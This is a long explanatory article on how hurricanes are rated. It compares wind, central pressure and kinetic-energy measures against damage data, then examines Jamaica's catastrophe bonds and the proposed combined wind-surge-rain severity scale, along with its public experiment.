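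The World Bank replied that a looser trigger would cost Jamaica more and that the terms were clear from the start. Michael Bennett, who runs the bank's work on such deals, said, "The parameter isn't the fine print, it is the print." Insurance specialists call the gap between the payout and the actual loss basis risk. Jamaica could bear it in 2024 because it had other cover, including about $26.6 million from a regional insurance fund after Beryl. Artemis' *Jamaica’s disaster insurance funds sufficient for Beryl despite no cat bond payout* quotes a risk finance adviser who considered Jamaica's funds sufficient without the bond. In 2022, the Philippines let its catastrophe bond lapse in favor of insurance that pays for assessed losses.

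Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025 as a Category 5. Nine days after landfall, the firm appointed to calculate the payout confirmed that the full $150 million from Jamaica's catastrophe bond was due. According to the World Bank (2025), the firm used only the storm's central pressure and path as the National Hurricane Center had reported them, so no one had to inspect houses. The World Bank had promised payment within weeks for the same reason when it described Jamaica's first bond, from 2021.

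Central pressure is a better payout trigger than wind speed for a bond like Jamaica's, regardless of how well either predicts damage, because a dropsonde in the eye can measure pressure directly, while the maximum sustained wind is only an estimate. Artemis reports that the calculation for Jamaica used the hurricane center's working track file, which was available almost immediately, whereas older bonds had waited weeks for a final version that might include analysts' revisions. Jamaica's claim was settled long before the center revised Melissa's peak wind.

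In May 2026 Jamaica bought a larger bond with the same design. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) lists $200 million of cover for four years, at a risk margin of 6.75 percent a year, or $13.5 million. The modelled average payout is 2.48 percent a year, or about $5 million, so Jamaica pays well over twice what it can expect to get back, in return for a large sum within days of a disaster. The chance that a storm triggers any payment is 3.86 percent a year, or about one in seven over the four years.

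## How well wind speed and other single measures predict damage

Researchers have compared wind speed with central pressure, which Jamaica's catastrophe bonds already use, and with the total energy of a storm's winds. Central pressure predicts damage better than wind speed does, but it still ranks some storms wrongly. A better measurement would fix the categories if they predict damage poorly because they use wind speed, but if no single number can describe a hurricane, any replacement will misjudge different storms.

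### Damage per category

Damage from US hurricanes generally rises about fourfold with each category, according to NOAA. At that rate, a Category 5 hurricane would be 256 times as damaging as a Category 1. In the loss records that Stewart cites, it is 144 times as damaging. Damage in those records rises by an average factor of about 3.5 per category, but by a factor of only 1.5 from Category 4 to 5. The 1.5 figure is weak evidence because only three Category 5 hurricanes struck the US mainland between 1900 and 2005.

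To compare storms from different decades, researchers normalize the losses, which means estimating what each storm would cost if it struck today. Hurricane Frederic caused $2.3 billion in damage in 1979. By 2005, prices had risen by a factor of 2.275, real wealth per home by a factor of 1.424, and the number of homes in the affected counties by a factor of 1.549. Multiplying the original damage by all three factors gives a normalized loss of $11.5 billion.

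The fourfold rule describes typical storms, but damage from individual storms can differ greatly from it. In 2005 dollars, Category 4 hurricanes did an average of $12 billion of damage where fewer than a million people lived in the affected coastal counties, and $84 billion where more than three million did. This sevenfold difference is larger than the difference between most adjacent categories. Agnes, a Category 1 hurricane in 1972, did about $17 billion of damage in the Northeast, mainly through flooding, compared with about $15 billion for the median Category 4 hurricane.

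### Central pressure compared with wind speed

*Surface Pressure a More Skillful Predictor of Normalized Hurricane Damage than Maximum Sustained Wind* (Klotzbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) compares the two measures for 165 landfalls on the US mainland between 1900 and 2018. The ten costliest landfalls account for 52 percent of the total damage, so an ordinary correlation would mostly reflect those ten. The paper instead uses rank correlation, which compares the storms' order by strength with their order by damage. A value of 1 means the stronger storm always did more damage, and 0 means strength and damage were unrelated.

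| Outcome and storms | Rank correlation with wind speed | Rank correlation with central pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Damage, all landfalls, 1900–2018 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Damage, Texas to Florida, 1900–2018 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Damage, Georgia to Maine, 1900–2018 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Damage, all landfalls, 2007–2018 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Direct deaths, 1988–2018 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

From Texas to Florida, wind speed predicts damage almost as well as pressure, and the difference is not statistically significant. Most of pressure's advantage comes from the coast north of Florida. Hurricanes tend to grow as they move north, so a storm there can be very large even with moderate peak winds. The difference is most striking for 2007 to 2018, but that result is also the least reliable because it comes from only 15 landfalls, including Ike and Sandy.

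Klotzbach and colleagues also tested defining a "major" hurricane by a central pressure of 960 millibars or less instead of by Category 3 winds. They chose this threshold because about the same share of Atlantic storms reach it at some point (22 percent) as reach Category 3 winds (21 percent), not because it fit the damage. Of the 61 landfalls that did at least $5 billion of normalized damage, 84 percent were major by pressure and 69 percent by wind. All 25 landfalls that did at least $20 billion were major by pressure, while Ike, Sandy and Florence fell short of the wind threshold.

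Part of this improvement comes from classifying more storms as major, because 80 landfalls were major by pressure and only 67 by wind. Judging by the percentages, the pressure threshold included nine more of the $5 billion storms and four more that were less costly. A fairer comparison uses the same number of storms for each measure. Of the 58 hurricanes that struck the mainland between 1988 and 2021, the 19 with the lowest pressure did more damage, by both mean and median, than the 19 with the strongest winds.

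Pressure is also easier to measure than wind speed. In a simulation that Klotzbach and colleagues cite, even a perfectly placed wind gauge underestimated a hurricane's peak wind by 10 to 20 percent on average, while a barometer in the path of the eye was wrong by only 1 to 3 millibars. Months after Hurricane Michael made landfall, the National Hurricane Center raised it to Category 5. Klotzbach and colleagues calculate that Michael had a 39 percent chance of being a Category 5 based on the original wind estimate and a 72 percent chance based on the revised one. On a pressure scale, the chance would have been above 99.9 percent from the start.

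Neither wind speed nor pressure measures what lies in the storm's path. Hurricane Bret came ashore in 1999 with 100-knot winds and a pressure of 951 millibars, but it hit Kenedy County, Texas, which had 414 residents, and did only about $60 million of damage. Hurricane Isaias, a Category 1 with a pressure of 986 millibars, did $3.5 billion of damage along the densely populated East Coast in 2020.

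Central pressure is also an incomplete guide to rain damage, because slow storms usually drop more rain on any one place and pressure does not measure forward speed. Florence, in 2018, counts as a successful prediction from pressure because its 956 millibars would have made it a major hurricane, but rain and inland flooding caused most of its damage. The low pressure reflected the storm's large size, and large storms usually rain over a wider area, but forecasters could not have used it to predict how long the rain would last.

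### Known storms on a pressure scale

Klotzbach and colleagues propose keeping the five categories but assigning them by pressure: 976–990 millibars for Category 1, 961–975 for Category 2, 946–960 for Category 3, 926–945 for Category 4, and 925 or below for Category 5. The table applies these ranges to six storms.

| Storm | Category by wind | Central pressure (millibars) | Category by pressure | Peak surge (feet) |
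|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katrina, 2005 | 3 | 920 | 5 | 28 |
| Charley, 2004 | 4 | 941 | 4 | about 7 |
| Sandy, 2012 | 1 (post-tropical) | 945 | 4 | 13 |
| Ivan, 2004 | 3 | 946 | 3 | 10–12 |
| Dennis, 2005 | 3 | 946 | 3 | 6–8 |
| Ike, 2008 | 2 | 950 | 3 | about 20 |

The pressure scale rates Katrina and Sandy much better than the wind scale does. But it still ranks Charley above Ike and separates Ivan from Dennis no better than the wind scale, so it would have misled many of the same people.

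### Why pressure reflects both wind and size

Air circling a hurricane stays in its path because the higher pressure outside pushes it inward. That push has to balance the outward tendency of air moving in a circle and the effect of the Earth's rotation. For each metre toward the center, the pressure falls by:

air density × (wind speed² ÷ distance from center + f × wind speed)

Here f is the Coriolis parameter, which measures the effect of the Earth's rotation and increases from zero at the equator toward the poles. The total drop in pressure is the sum of these small drops from the edge of the storm to its center. Central pressure therefore depends on the winds at every distance from the center, while maximum sustained wind is the speed at only one spot. A wide hurricane has a lower central pressure than a compact one with the same peak wind because the drops add up over a longer distance.

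Chavas, Knaff and Klotzbach (2024), in *A simple model for predicting tropical cyclone minimum central pressure from intensity*, turned this balance into a formula that forecasters can use:

pressure drop in millibars = 3.37 + 0.0128 V² + 4.837 S − 92.689 S ÷ V

V is the maximum sustained wind in metres per second. S is half of f multiplied by the average distance, in metres, from the center to the edge of the 34-knot winds. The team took the form of the equation from theory and its four numbers from storms that aircraft measured between 2004 and 2022.

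In the formula, a larger hurricane has a larger pressure drop than a smaller one at the same wind speed and latitude. For example, two hurricanes at 30°N could both have winds of 50 metres per second, just inside Category 3, with 34-knot winds reaching 150 km from the center in one and 400 km in the other. Their pressure drops would be about 52 and 79 millibars. If the surrounding pressure is 1,010 millibars, their central pressures would be about 958 and 931 millibars, making the smaller storm a Category 3 and the larger one a Category 4 on the proposed pressure scale.

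Wind speed alone explains 89.4 percent of the variation in central pressure among the storms in the study, and the full formula explains 94.4 percent. So in the tropics, forecasters usually learn much the same thing from either measure. The relationship is weaker farther north. Among hurricanes that struck between 1988 and 2021, the rank correlation between wind and pressure was 0.93 from Texas to Florida but only 0.28 from Georgia to Maine.

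Central pressure also depends on latitude and on the pressure around the storm, neither of which in itself makes a hurricane more dangerous. The formula for predicting central pressure works badly for storms turning post-tropical. For Sandy on its last day, it gave a figure below 900 millibars, when the actual pressure was about 940.

A low central pressure can come from violent winds in a small storm or moderate winds in a huge one, and pressure alone cannot distinguish the two. Charley was the first kind of storm and Ike the second, which is why pressure could not rank them correctly.

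### Measuring the energy of the whole storm

A more direct way to include size is to add up the energy of the wind over the whole storm. Powell and Reinhold (2007), in *Tropical Cyclone Destructive Potential by Integrated Kinetic Energy*, proposed doing this after Katrina. Their measure, integrated kinetic energy, is the sum of

½ × air density × wind speed² × volume

over a layer of air one metre deep, centered 10 metres above the surface. They set the air density at 1 kg per cubic metre and give the result in terajoules (trillions of joules).

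A simplified storm with a steady wind of 40 metres per second across a circle 100 km in radius has about 25 terajoules of kinetic energy. Raising the wind speed by 20 percent increases this to 36 terajoules, while doubling the radius increases it to 100. In practice, size affects a storm's energy more than wind speed does because size varies more. In the 23 sets of wind measurements that Powell and Reinhold analyzed, peak winds differed by a factor of about two, and the reach of tropical-storm-force winds differed by a factor of more than four.

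They turned the energy into separate ratings for surge and wind, each running from 0 to just under 6. The surge rating uses the energy of all winds above 18 metres per second, about tropical-storm force. The wind rating gives more weight to stronger winds. Insurance claims from hurricanes Andrew, Hugo and Opal showed typical losses of about 2, 12 and 60 percent of a home's insured value at three increasing levels of wind, so the wind rating multiplies the energy at those levels by 1, 6 and 30.

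A year earlier, Lakshmi Kantha, an engineer at the University of Colorado, had called for retiring the Saffir–Simpson scale. His intensity index divides the maximum sustained wind by 33 metres per second and squares the result. A hurricane at the bottom of Category 1 scores 1, and one with winds of 81 metres per second (181 mph) scores 6. The index removes the jumps between categories, but like the wind scale, it uses only maximum sustained wind and ignores the storm's size.

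Kantha's other index, for overall hazard, does include storm size. It rises in proportion to the radius of hurricane-force winds and the cube of the peak wind speed, and it is higher for slower storms. Powell and Reinhold object that the index becomes enormous when a storm stalls, and that cubing the wind speed, which is already hard to measure, magnifies any error in it. A 10 percent overestimate of wind speed raises the index by 33 percent.

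| Storm at landfall | Category | Kantha's intensity index | Energy of winds above 18 m/s (terajoules) | Wind rating | Surge rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew, Florida, 1992 | 5 | 5.2 | 20 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Camille, Mississippi, 1969 | 5 | 5.0 | 63 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Charley, Florida, 2004 | 4 | 4.1 | 11 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Dennis, Florida, 2005 | 3 | 2.7 | 40 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Katrina, Louisiana, 2005 | 3 | 3.0 | 122 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
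| Isabel, North Carolina, 2003 | 2 | 1.9 | 174 | 3.4 | 5.6 |

By this measure, Katrina had nearly twice the energy of Camille. In its last day over the Gulf, Katrina weakened from Category 5 to Category 3, but its energy fell only from 124 to 122 terajoules, so residents who followed the energy instead of the category would have had no reason to feel relieved on Monday morning.

Errors in the peak wind also have little effect on the measure. When Powell and Reinhold raised the figure for Andrew's peak wind by 20 percent, the calculated energy of its winds above tropical-storm force rose by only 0.18 percent.

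Katrina's winds at landfall had 194 terajoules of damage-weighted kinetic energy and Andrew's had 85, although Andrew's wind damage was notoriously severe. Powell and Reinhold therefore reserved wind ratings above 4 for storms with winds of at least 55 metres per second and used a different formula for them, which brought peak wind back into the rating. Hsu and Blanchard's *Comments on “Tropical Cyclone Destructive Potential by Integrated Kinetic Energy”* found that peak wind alone explains about 70 percent of the variation in the wind rating, and that the reach of tropical-storm-force winds explains about 84 percent of the variation in the surge rating. Forecasters already publish both measures, which would provide most of the same information as the ratings.

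In a comment on *Tropical Cyclone Destructive Potential by Integrated Kinetic Energy*, published under the same title, Kantha argued that adding up energy over the whole storm suits hurricanes in the open ocean better than those making landfall. Severe damage is usually confined to a strip along the coast. Doubling a storm's radius quadruples its area but only roughly doubles the length of that strip.

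Damage records support his doubts. For the 58 hurricanes that struck the mainland United States between 1988 and 2021, the rank correlation with normalized damage was 0.65 for integrated kinetic energy, 0.67 for wind speed and 0.83 for central pressure. Kinetic energy did much better than wind speed from Georgia to Maine but worse from Texas to Florida. It gives a lot of weight to moderate winds far from the center, which do little damage to buildings. Measurement error may also weaken the correlation, because the extent of a storm's winds is uncertain by roughly 20 percent even at landfall.

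The surge rating also leaves out the coast. Isabel scored higher than Katrina, though Katrina's surge was the highest of any storm in the table. In 2010 Irish and Resio proposed a surge scale that includes the width of the shallow sea floor as well as the storm's pressure and size. Such a scale should match the real surge more closely, but a hurricane's rating would then depend on which coast it hits.

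Simpson and Saffir published comments on the energy ratings in 2007. Powell and Reinhold (2007) replied that the scale was a very valuable tool for warning people and that their own work could be a foundation for an "enhanced Saffir–Simpson scale", like the enhanced scale forecasters had recently adopted for tornadoes.

### How many dangerous cases an alert misses

A simple calculation shows why even a good single measure misses many dangerous cases. Suppose that wind and water are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of the two. Their correlation is r. Officials issue an alert whenever the wind is above its median, and people are in danger whenever the water is above its median. The share of dangerous cases with no alert is:

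share missed = ½ − arcsin(r) ÷ π

The formula comes from plotting each case as a point and rescaling the plot so that the points spread evenly in all directions. The cases with both high wind and high water then fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), out of 2π for the whole circle. Half of all cases are dangerous, so dividing the wedge's share of the circle by one half gives the proportion of dangerous cases that get an alert.

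The share missed grows with a stricter threshold. The right-hand column below applies when officials issue alerts only for the top tenth of winds and only the top tenth of water levels are dangerous.

| Correlation between wind and water | Missed, with both thresholds at the median | Missed, with both thresholds at the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 31% |

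A correlation of 0.9 is higher than almost any in the hurricane studies, but an alert based on wind speed would still miss nearly a third of the most dangerous tenth of storms at that correlation. Officials could catch more of these storms by lowering the wind threshold, but they would also issue more false alarms. This illustrative calculation is not fitted to hurricane data, and hurricane winds and surges do not follow bell curves, so the real share missed could be higher or lower.

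### A sixth category for wind

Some scientists want to divide Category 5, which has no upper limit. In 2024 the climate scientists Michael Wehner and James Kossin examined a hypothetical Category 6 for winds above 192 mph. Five storms had already passed that speed, all in the Pacific since 2013. They argued that an open-ended top category understates a risk that grows as the climate warms.

Hurricane Melissa's destruction in Jamaica in 2025 renewed calls for a Category 6. Melissa would still have been a Category 5 under Wehner and Kossin's threshold, because its final wind estimate of 190 mph was one 5-knot step too low. That gap is smaller than the usual error in wind estimates, so forecasters would often be unable to tell whether a storm belonged in the new category. A continuous index such as Kantha's, on which Melissa would score about 6.6, would avoid the argument over where to draw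 the line.

Simpson saw no reason for a Category 6, because he and Saffir had designed the scale to measure potential damage to buildings. Categories 4 and 5 already share the same damage summary, so a sixth would add little. A Category 6 might help engineers and climate researchers, who need to distinguish between extreme winds, but they can use the wind speed itself.

A storm may also weaken to a lower category before landfall. Patricia, in 2015, had the strongest winds of any hurricane on record, but it struck western Mexico as a Category 4, according to Chavas and colleagues. If forecasters had called it a "Category 6" the day before, people might have taken the lower number as good news, as some North Carolina residents did when forecasters downgraded Irene.

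The main objection to adding a wind category above 5 is that it would not help people threatened by water. Wehner and Kossin themselves acknowledged that it would not improve warnings about surge and inland flooding. It also would not have changed the ratings of Katrina, Ike or Sandy at landfall, unless the new category covered combined hazards instead of wind alone.

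## Combining wind, surge and rain in one category

Under the proposed Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale, a forecaster would rate a storm separately for wind, storm surge and rain, then combine the three ratings into one category from 0 to 6. Researchers in the Netherlands and at the University of South Florida developed the scale. *Adequately Reflecting the Severity of Tropical Cyclones* (Bloemendaal, de Moel and colleagues, 2021) presents it as a way to warn each community before a storm comes ashore.

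The original scale listed the surge to expect from a given wind speed. The severity scale would use the surge that SLOSH, the Weather Service's surge model, predicts for the actual storm and coast, so a hurricane with Category 2 winds could get a 5 for surge. Bloemendaal and colleagues compared nine existing methods, including the wind scale. Only one covered wind, surge and rain, and it needed data from after landfall.

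### Where the thresholds come from

The wind thresholds come from the Saffir–Simpson wind scale. Surge and rain had no official categories, so the team set its own, using 90 landfalls in the North Atlantic region between 1996 and 2018. For each landfall, it took the maximum wind, surge and rainfall within 100 km of the point where the storm came ashore.

Category 1 for surge begins at 0.75 metres (2.5 feet), because surges below that height had generally done very little harm. Category 5 begins at 4 metres (13 feet), chosen with damaging surges such as Michael's (4.26 metres) and Rita's (4.57 metres) in mind. Rain reaches Category 5 above 750 mm (30 inches), because the hurricane center had called the effects of such totals catastrophic. The lowest rain category is meant to include an hour or so of heavy rain or two to four hours of moderate rain, roughly 3 to 4 inches. The team then spaced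 the thresholds in between evenly.

Bloemendaal and colleagues call the choice of thresholds "inherently subjective", as the even spacing illustrates. Wind damage rises about fourfold with each category, but no comparable research exists for surge and rain. The method for combining the ratings treats equal categories as equally severe, although nobody knows whether a Category 3 surge does as much damage as a Category 3 wind.

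If the surge categories were evenly spaced, each would span about 2.7 feet. But in the team's later experiment, 8 feet was a Category 2 surge and 10 feet a Category 4, which leaves less than 2 feet for Category 3. The team's scale also rates high surges more severely than the original scale did. For example, a 14-foot surge would be a Category 5 instead of a Category 4.

At the top of the scale, storms of very different severity get the same rating. Katrina's surge of nearly 28 feet and Rita's of 15 feet are both Category 5. Harvey dropped 1,538 mm of rain and Florence 913 mm, and both are Category 5 for rainfall. At the low end, the team acknowledges that no single rainfall threshold suits every city, because the amount of rain that causes flooding depends on the city's drains.

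### How three ratings become one

The combined category has to satisfy three rules:

1. It is never lower than the highest of the three ratings.
2. If two hazards have the same rating, of 3 or more, and the third is lower, the combined category is one higher than the shared rating.
3. It is 6 if two hazards are Category 5, or if two are Category 4 and one is Category 5.

Adding the ratings themselves would break these rules, because a storm rated 2 for each hazard would total 6 and outrank a storm rated 5 for surge and nothing else. The team therefore converts each rating into points and adds the points. Category 4 is worth 20 points and Category 5 is worth 40, so two Category 4 hazards count as much as one Category 5. The two combinations in the third rule, two Category 5 hazards or two Category 4s and one Category 5, each total 80 points.

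The paper's worked example is Hurricane Florence, which had Category 1 wind, a Category 4 surge and Category 5 rain when it reached North Carolina in 2018. Those ratings are worth 0.5, 20 and 40 points, which add up to 60.5, but the paper gives the total as 65.5. The error doesn't change the final category, because a storm with only one Category 5 hazard and one Category 4 hazard is a Category 5 under the rules.

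Guzzo's public account of the scale, *USF professor leads push for hurricane scale to include storm surge*, changes the second rule. It raises the final number by one whenever two hazards are Category 3 or higher, without requiring them to be equal, which would make Florence a Category 6. Live Science's *'Now is the time'* gives the stricter version, which matches the paper.

| Storm and place | Wind | Surge | Rain | Combined category |
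|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katrina, Louisiana–Mississippi border, 2005 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Florence, North Carolina, 2018 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Ike, Texas, 2008 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Matthew, Cuba, 2016 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Allison, Texas, 2001 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Wilma, Mexico, 2005 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Sandy, New Jersey, 2012 | 1 | 2 or less | 2 or less | 2 |

Katrina and Ike get high ratings on the severity scale, which they did not get on the wind scale. The severity scale also ranks Ike above Charley's Florida landfall, while rankings by wind speed or central pressure do not. Charley had Category 4 winds there but a surge of only about 7 feet, so it would stay a Category 4 unless its rain was extreme.

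The drawback of a combined category is that storms with very different hazards can all be rated 5. Allison was a tropical storm whose danger was nearly all rain, Katrina's danger was mostly storm surge, and Matthew had no single Category 5 hazard. A resident who hears "Category 5" still doesn't know whether to leave the beach, avoid a creek or board up the windows.

The combined category is also never lower than the wind category. Of the 90 landfalls, 27 kept their category and 63 rose. Eight of those rose by three or more categories, including Allison's two landfalls, which rose by five. In the team's data, 14 storms had a combined rating of 5 or 6 somewhere, but only two of them, Michael and Irma, had Category 5 winds there. If forecasters used the combined scale, the top categories would become much more common, and residents might take them less seriously.

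This makes the comparison with damage hard to interpret. Of the 20 costliest US storms in the period, 16 rate a 3 or higher on the severity scale, including nine of the top ten. But a scale that moves most storms to a higher category will rate more of the costly ones a 3 or higher, whatever it measures. A useful comparison would also include how many storms that caused little damage rate a 3 or higher, which the paper does not report.

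### Sandy's rating depends on the place

Sandy is the exception in the top ten. Its worst surge was around New York City, about 150 km north of landfall and so outside the 100 km circle. Bloemendaal and colleagues put the surge there at more than 4 metres, which alone would have made Sandy a Category 5 in New York.

That figure is probably too high, since the highest surge measured in the region was just under 3.9 metres. It looks like a storm tide, because the water at the Battery peaked at 4.3 metres above the low-tide level. With 3.9 metres, the worst-hit part of the New York area would be a Category 4. Either way, the landfall rating was at least two categories too low for the place where most of the damage happened, even though the rating included surge and rain.

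The team instead rates each place separately. Their map of Hurricane Harvey runs from Category 0 at the edges of the storm to Category 5 around Houston and Port Arthur, where the wind scale mostly shows a tropical storm. A map like this would have given New York its own rating for Sandy.

Local ratings fix the problem but lose the scale's main attraction, a single number for the whole storm. Television would probably still report the highest local category, and people elsewhere would have to look up their own, as they already must with the surge map, which gives a depth in feet.

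A local rating can also reassure people who are in danger. StateScoop's *Researchers propose a more holistic way of classifying hurricanes* quotes Nadia Bloemendaal as saying that Hurricane Helene in 2024 would have been a Category 2 for surge at Tampa, with higher ratings farther up the coast. She meant this as an improvement on the warnings people got. But all of Helene's surge deaths were in the Tampa Bay area. Her co-author Jennifer Collins, of the University of South Florida, says in the same article that residents keep telling her they won't evacuate for a Category 1 or 2.

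### Rating a storm before it arrives

Bloemendaal and colleagues designed and tested the scale with measurements from after each storm. They consider forecast errors small enough that using forecasts instead would make no substantial difference. In 2018 the hurricane center's track forecasts were off by an average of 44 km at 12 hours and 344 km at five days. The center's annual report on forecast accuracy does not include errors for surge or rain.

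That assumption is too optimistic for surge. NOAA's assessment of Sandy found that a change of track 12 hours before landfall can change the surge at one place by 10 feet or more, which is nearly four of the scale's surge categories. Before Milton, the forecast of 10 to 15 feet would have given Tampa Bay a 4 or 5 for surge, but the wind blew water out of the bay. Forecasters would also have to decide whether to rate the most likely surge or, as the official flooding map does, a height with a 10 percent chance of being exceeded. The two can easily differ by more than one category.

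The combined scale does not account for one hazard worsening another. When a high surge stops rivers from draining into the sea, moderate rain can cause a serious flood. Bloemendaal and colleagues acknowledge this, but on their scale a 2 for surge and a 2 for rain still combine to a 2.

A storm over open water has no surge or rain rating, so the team would use its wind category. Residents would hear a number for wind alone, perhaps for days, before hearing one for all three hazards. Scientific American's *Hurricane Communication Is as Complex as the Storms Themselves*, a blog post from the week after Florence, points out that people tend to hold on to the first thing they hear. According to the post, some would probably keep thinking about the wind even if forecasters introduced a broader scale closer to landfall.

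### The experiment

The team tested the scale on the public in an online experiment, reported in *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025). The journal accepted their hypotheses and main analyses before they collected the data, so they could not pick the tests that gave the most favorable results afterwards. Between October 30 and November 1, 2024, they recruited 4,000 residents of Gulf and East Coast states through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

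Each person read warnings about ten invented hurricanes approaching a fictional "Home City". Half saw the wind scale's category, and half saw the severity scale's combined category. Both groups saw the same wind speeds in miles per hour, surge heights in feet and rainfall in inches, but the second group also saw a category in brackets after each figure. Half of each group also saw a graphic, which made no significant difference to the intention to evacuate.

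The table lists the storms, with each hazard's rating in brackets.

| Storm | Wind (mph) | Surge (feet) | Rain (inches) | Wind scale | Severity scale | Main hazard in the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda | 70 (0) | 4 (1) | 8 (1) | 0 | 1 | Rain/surge |
| Sigma | 100 (2) | 4 (1) | 8 (1) | 2 | 2 | Wind |
| Omega | 100 (2) | 4 (1) | 20 (3) | 2 | 3 | Rain |
| Tau | 120 (3) | 8 (2) | 8 (1) | 3 | 3 | Wind |
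| Chi | 120 (3) | 8 (2) | 24 (4) | 3 | 4 | Rain |
| Nu | 85 (1) | 10 (4) | 31 (5) | 1 | 5 | Rain |
| Psi | 120 (3) | 4 (1) | 31 (5) | 3 | 5 | Rain |
| Phi | 120 (3) | 20 (5) | 12 (2) | 3 | 5 | Surge |
| Rho | 145 (4) | 20 (5) | 8 (1) | 4 | 5 | Surge |
| Theta | 145 (4) | 20 (5) | 31 (5) | 4 | 6 | Rain/surge |

After each warning, people named the storm's main hazard and earned a bonus for correct answers. They also rated how likely they were to evacuate, from 1 (very likely to stay) to 5 (very likely to go), and ticked the precautions they would take at home.

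| Average result | Wind scale | Severity scale |
|---|---|---|
| Main hazard correct, out of 10 storms | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Intention to evacuate, four storms rated at least two categories higher on the severity scale | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Intention to evacuate, two storms with the same category on both scales | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Sandbag score, four storms rated at least two categories higher | 3.16 | 3.24 |

The sandbag result is inconclusive. The difference was in the expected direction, but its p-value of 0.009 was above the strict limit of 0.005 that the team had set in advance. A second test did not show that the two groups were close enough to count as equal. In a separate regression on all ten storms, people shown the severity scale responded more to rain and surge when choosing sandbags, by about 2 percentage points per extra category of rain and 1 per extra category of surge. Window protection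 for the four higher-rated storms was practically the same in both groups, as the team had predicted.

Another regression estimated how much each hazard affected people's intention to evacuate. With wind-scale warnings, an extra category of wind raised the intention about three times as much as an extra category of rain, and a higher surge slightly lowered it. With severity-scale warnings, wind and rain raised it almost equally, and surge raised it too, but by less than a quarter as much as wind. These estimates are rough because they come from only ten combinations of hazards, but they suggest that surge worried people much less than wind even when both were labelled.

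### What the quiz measured

The gain in correct answers is the largest effect in the experiment and the easiest to overrate, because the answer key defines the main hazard as the one with the highest rating under the severity scale's own thresholds. People shown the severity scale could find the answer by picking the biggest number in brackets, while those shown the wind scale had to work out for themselves that 24 inches of rain is worse than a 120 mph wind, which is true only if one accepts the team's thresholds.

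Some answers in the key are debatable. The key lists wind for Tau, although the storm also brings 8 feet of surge. Lee County's evacuation chart lists Zones A and B for evacuation when that much surge is likely, while most people in solid houses could shelter from the wind. For Nu, a resident near the beach could reasonably fear 10 feet of surge more than 31 inches of rain.

Guessing one of the three hazards at random for each storm would give about three right answers out of ten. The wind-scale group averaged only 1.3, so many of them probably ranked the hazards differently from the answer key or named more than one. When Mol and colleagues accepted a wider range of answers, the overall average doubled from 2.5 to 5. The severity-scale group still did significantly better, so the key does not explain its whole advantage. Many people in that group got all ten right, but many others got none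 or one, so the labels seem to have been clear to only some of them.

### Separate labels or the combined number

Unlike the other group, the severity-scale group saw a category for each hazard, and its overall number was also different. No group saw the separate categories without a combined one. Bloemendaal and colleagues had written in 2021 that researchers should compare these two formats, so the experiment leaves the main question about a composite scale open.

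The combined category can't help anyone name the main hazard, because a category 5 looks the same whether it comes from rain or surge. The improvement in the quiz must therefore come almost entirely from the separate labels.

Evacuation intention for Sigma and Tau fell from 3.1 to 2.7. The combined number can't have caused this drop, because both groups saw the same overall category for these storms, 2 for Sigma and 3 for Tau. Mol and colleagues suggest that 8 feet of surge sounds less alarming when it is called "only" a Category 2. If so, the labels alone shifted intentions by 0.4 points, twice the 0.2-point rise for the four higher-rated storms. The labels could also have produced that rise, although the combined number may have contributed.

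Mol and colleagues see the drop as a possible correction, since people may overestimate a hazard when they have to interpret the figures themselves. That is reasonable for Sigma, with its 4 feet of surge, if Home City is mostly on high ground, but harder to accept for Tau, a major hurricane with enough surge to drown people in low-lying houses. In another analysis, the severity scale made people less inclined to evacuate for storms it rated 3 or below and more inclined to for those it rated 5 or 6. The team says the Category 3 result needs more study because many people use that category as their threshold for leaving.

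The rise is small partly because the wind-scale group already averaged 4.1 out of 5 for those four storms. Most people in that group had read the surge and rain figures and intended to leave, even though one storm was labelled Category 1 and two were labelled Category 3. A resident who hears only the category on television would not have those figures, so the experiment may understate how much a better category number would help that person. It also suggests that stating the figures plainly does much to persuade people to leave.

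Participants in the experiment did not actually have to evacuate. As Hurricane Sandy approached, the share of people who planned to leave fell sharply once officials issued evacuation orders. A difference of 0.2 points on a five-point scale may disappear with a drop like that. The participants also came from coastal states but did not necessarily live on the coast, so some may never face a storm surge.

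Mol and colleagues conclude that forecasting agencies should "strongly consider" moving to a scale that covers all the main hazards. Their data better support the narrower step of putting a rating next to each hazard, though even that would require care with low ratings.

### The case for one number

Collins argues that the category should reflect water hazards because many residents base their decisions on the category number, not only on the details of the hazard. She told Guzzo that "the higher category is important" for this reason.

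Her best example is Florence, which had winds of 150 mph over the Atlantic but was only a Category 1 at landfall. Collins told StateScoop that many people who had left then came back, and others on their way out gave up. A county spokeswoman in New Bern, North Carolina, where rescuers brought out 1,300 people, said many had stayed because the storm dropped from a Category 4 to a Category 2, according to the Press Herald. Like the emergency managers' reports after Ike, these are impressions, and no one counted the people involved. But the argument is still persuasive, because Florence would have been a Category 5 at the coast on the severity scale, so residents would have heard the category rise as the storm approached.

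Category 6 on Collins's severity scale means extreme danger from more than one hazard, unlike the sixth wind category that some climate scientists have discussed. Collins sees no need for a Category 6 on the wind scale, according to FOX Weather's *Researcher proposes new hurricane scale to better communicate storm risks*. Her own Category 6 could still make a 4 or 5 sound survivable, and storms such as Katrina and Ike would be one step below the top. *A Category 6 hurricane?* (Ebbs, Gewecke and Jacobo, 2024) reports the same worry from experts who oppose a sixth wind category.

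Supporters of a combined category usually cite Rappaport's death figures, which show that surge caused the most deaths. Those figures end in 2012, and rain caused more than half of the direct deaths over the next ten years. Rain is therefore the best reason for a broader scale, since surge already has its own map and warning.

### The case for separate ratings

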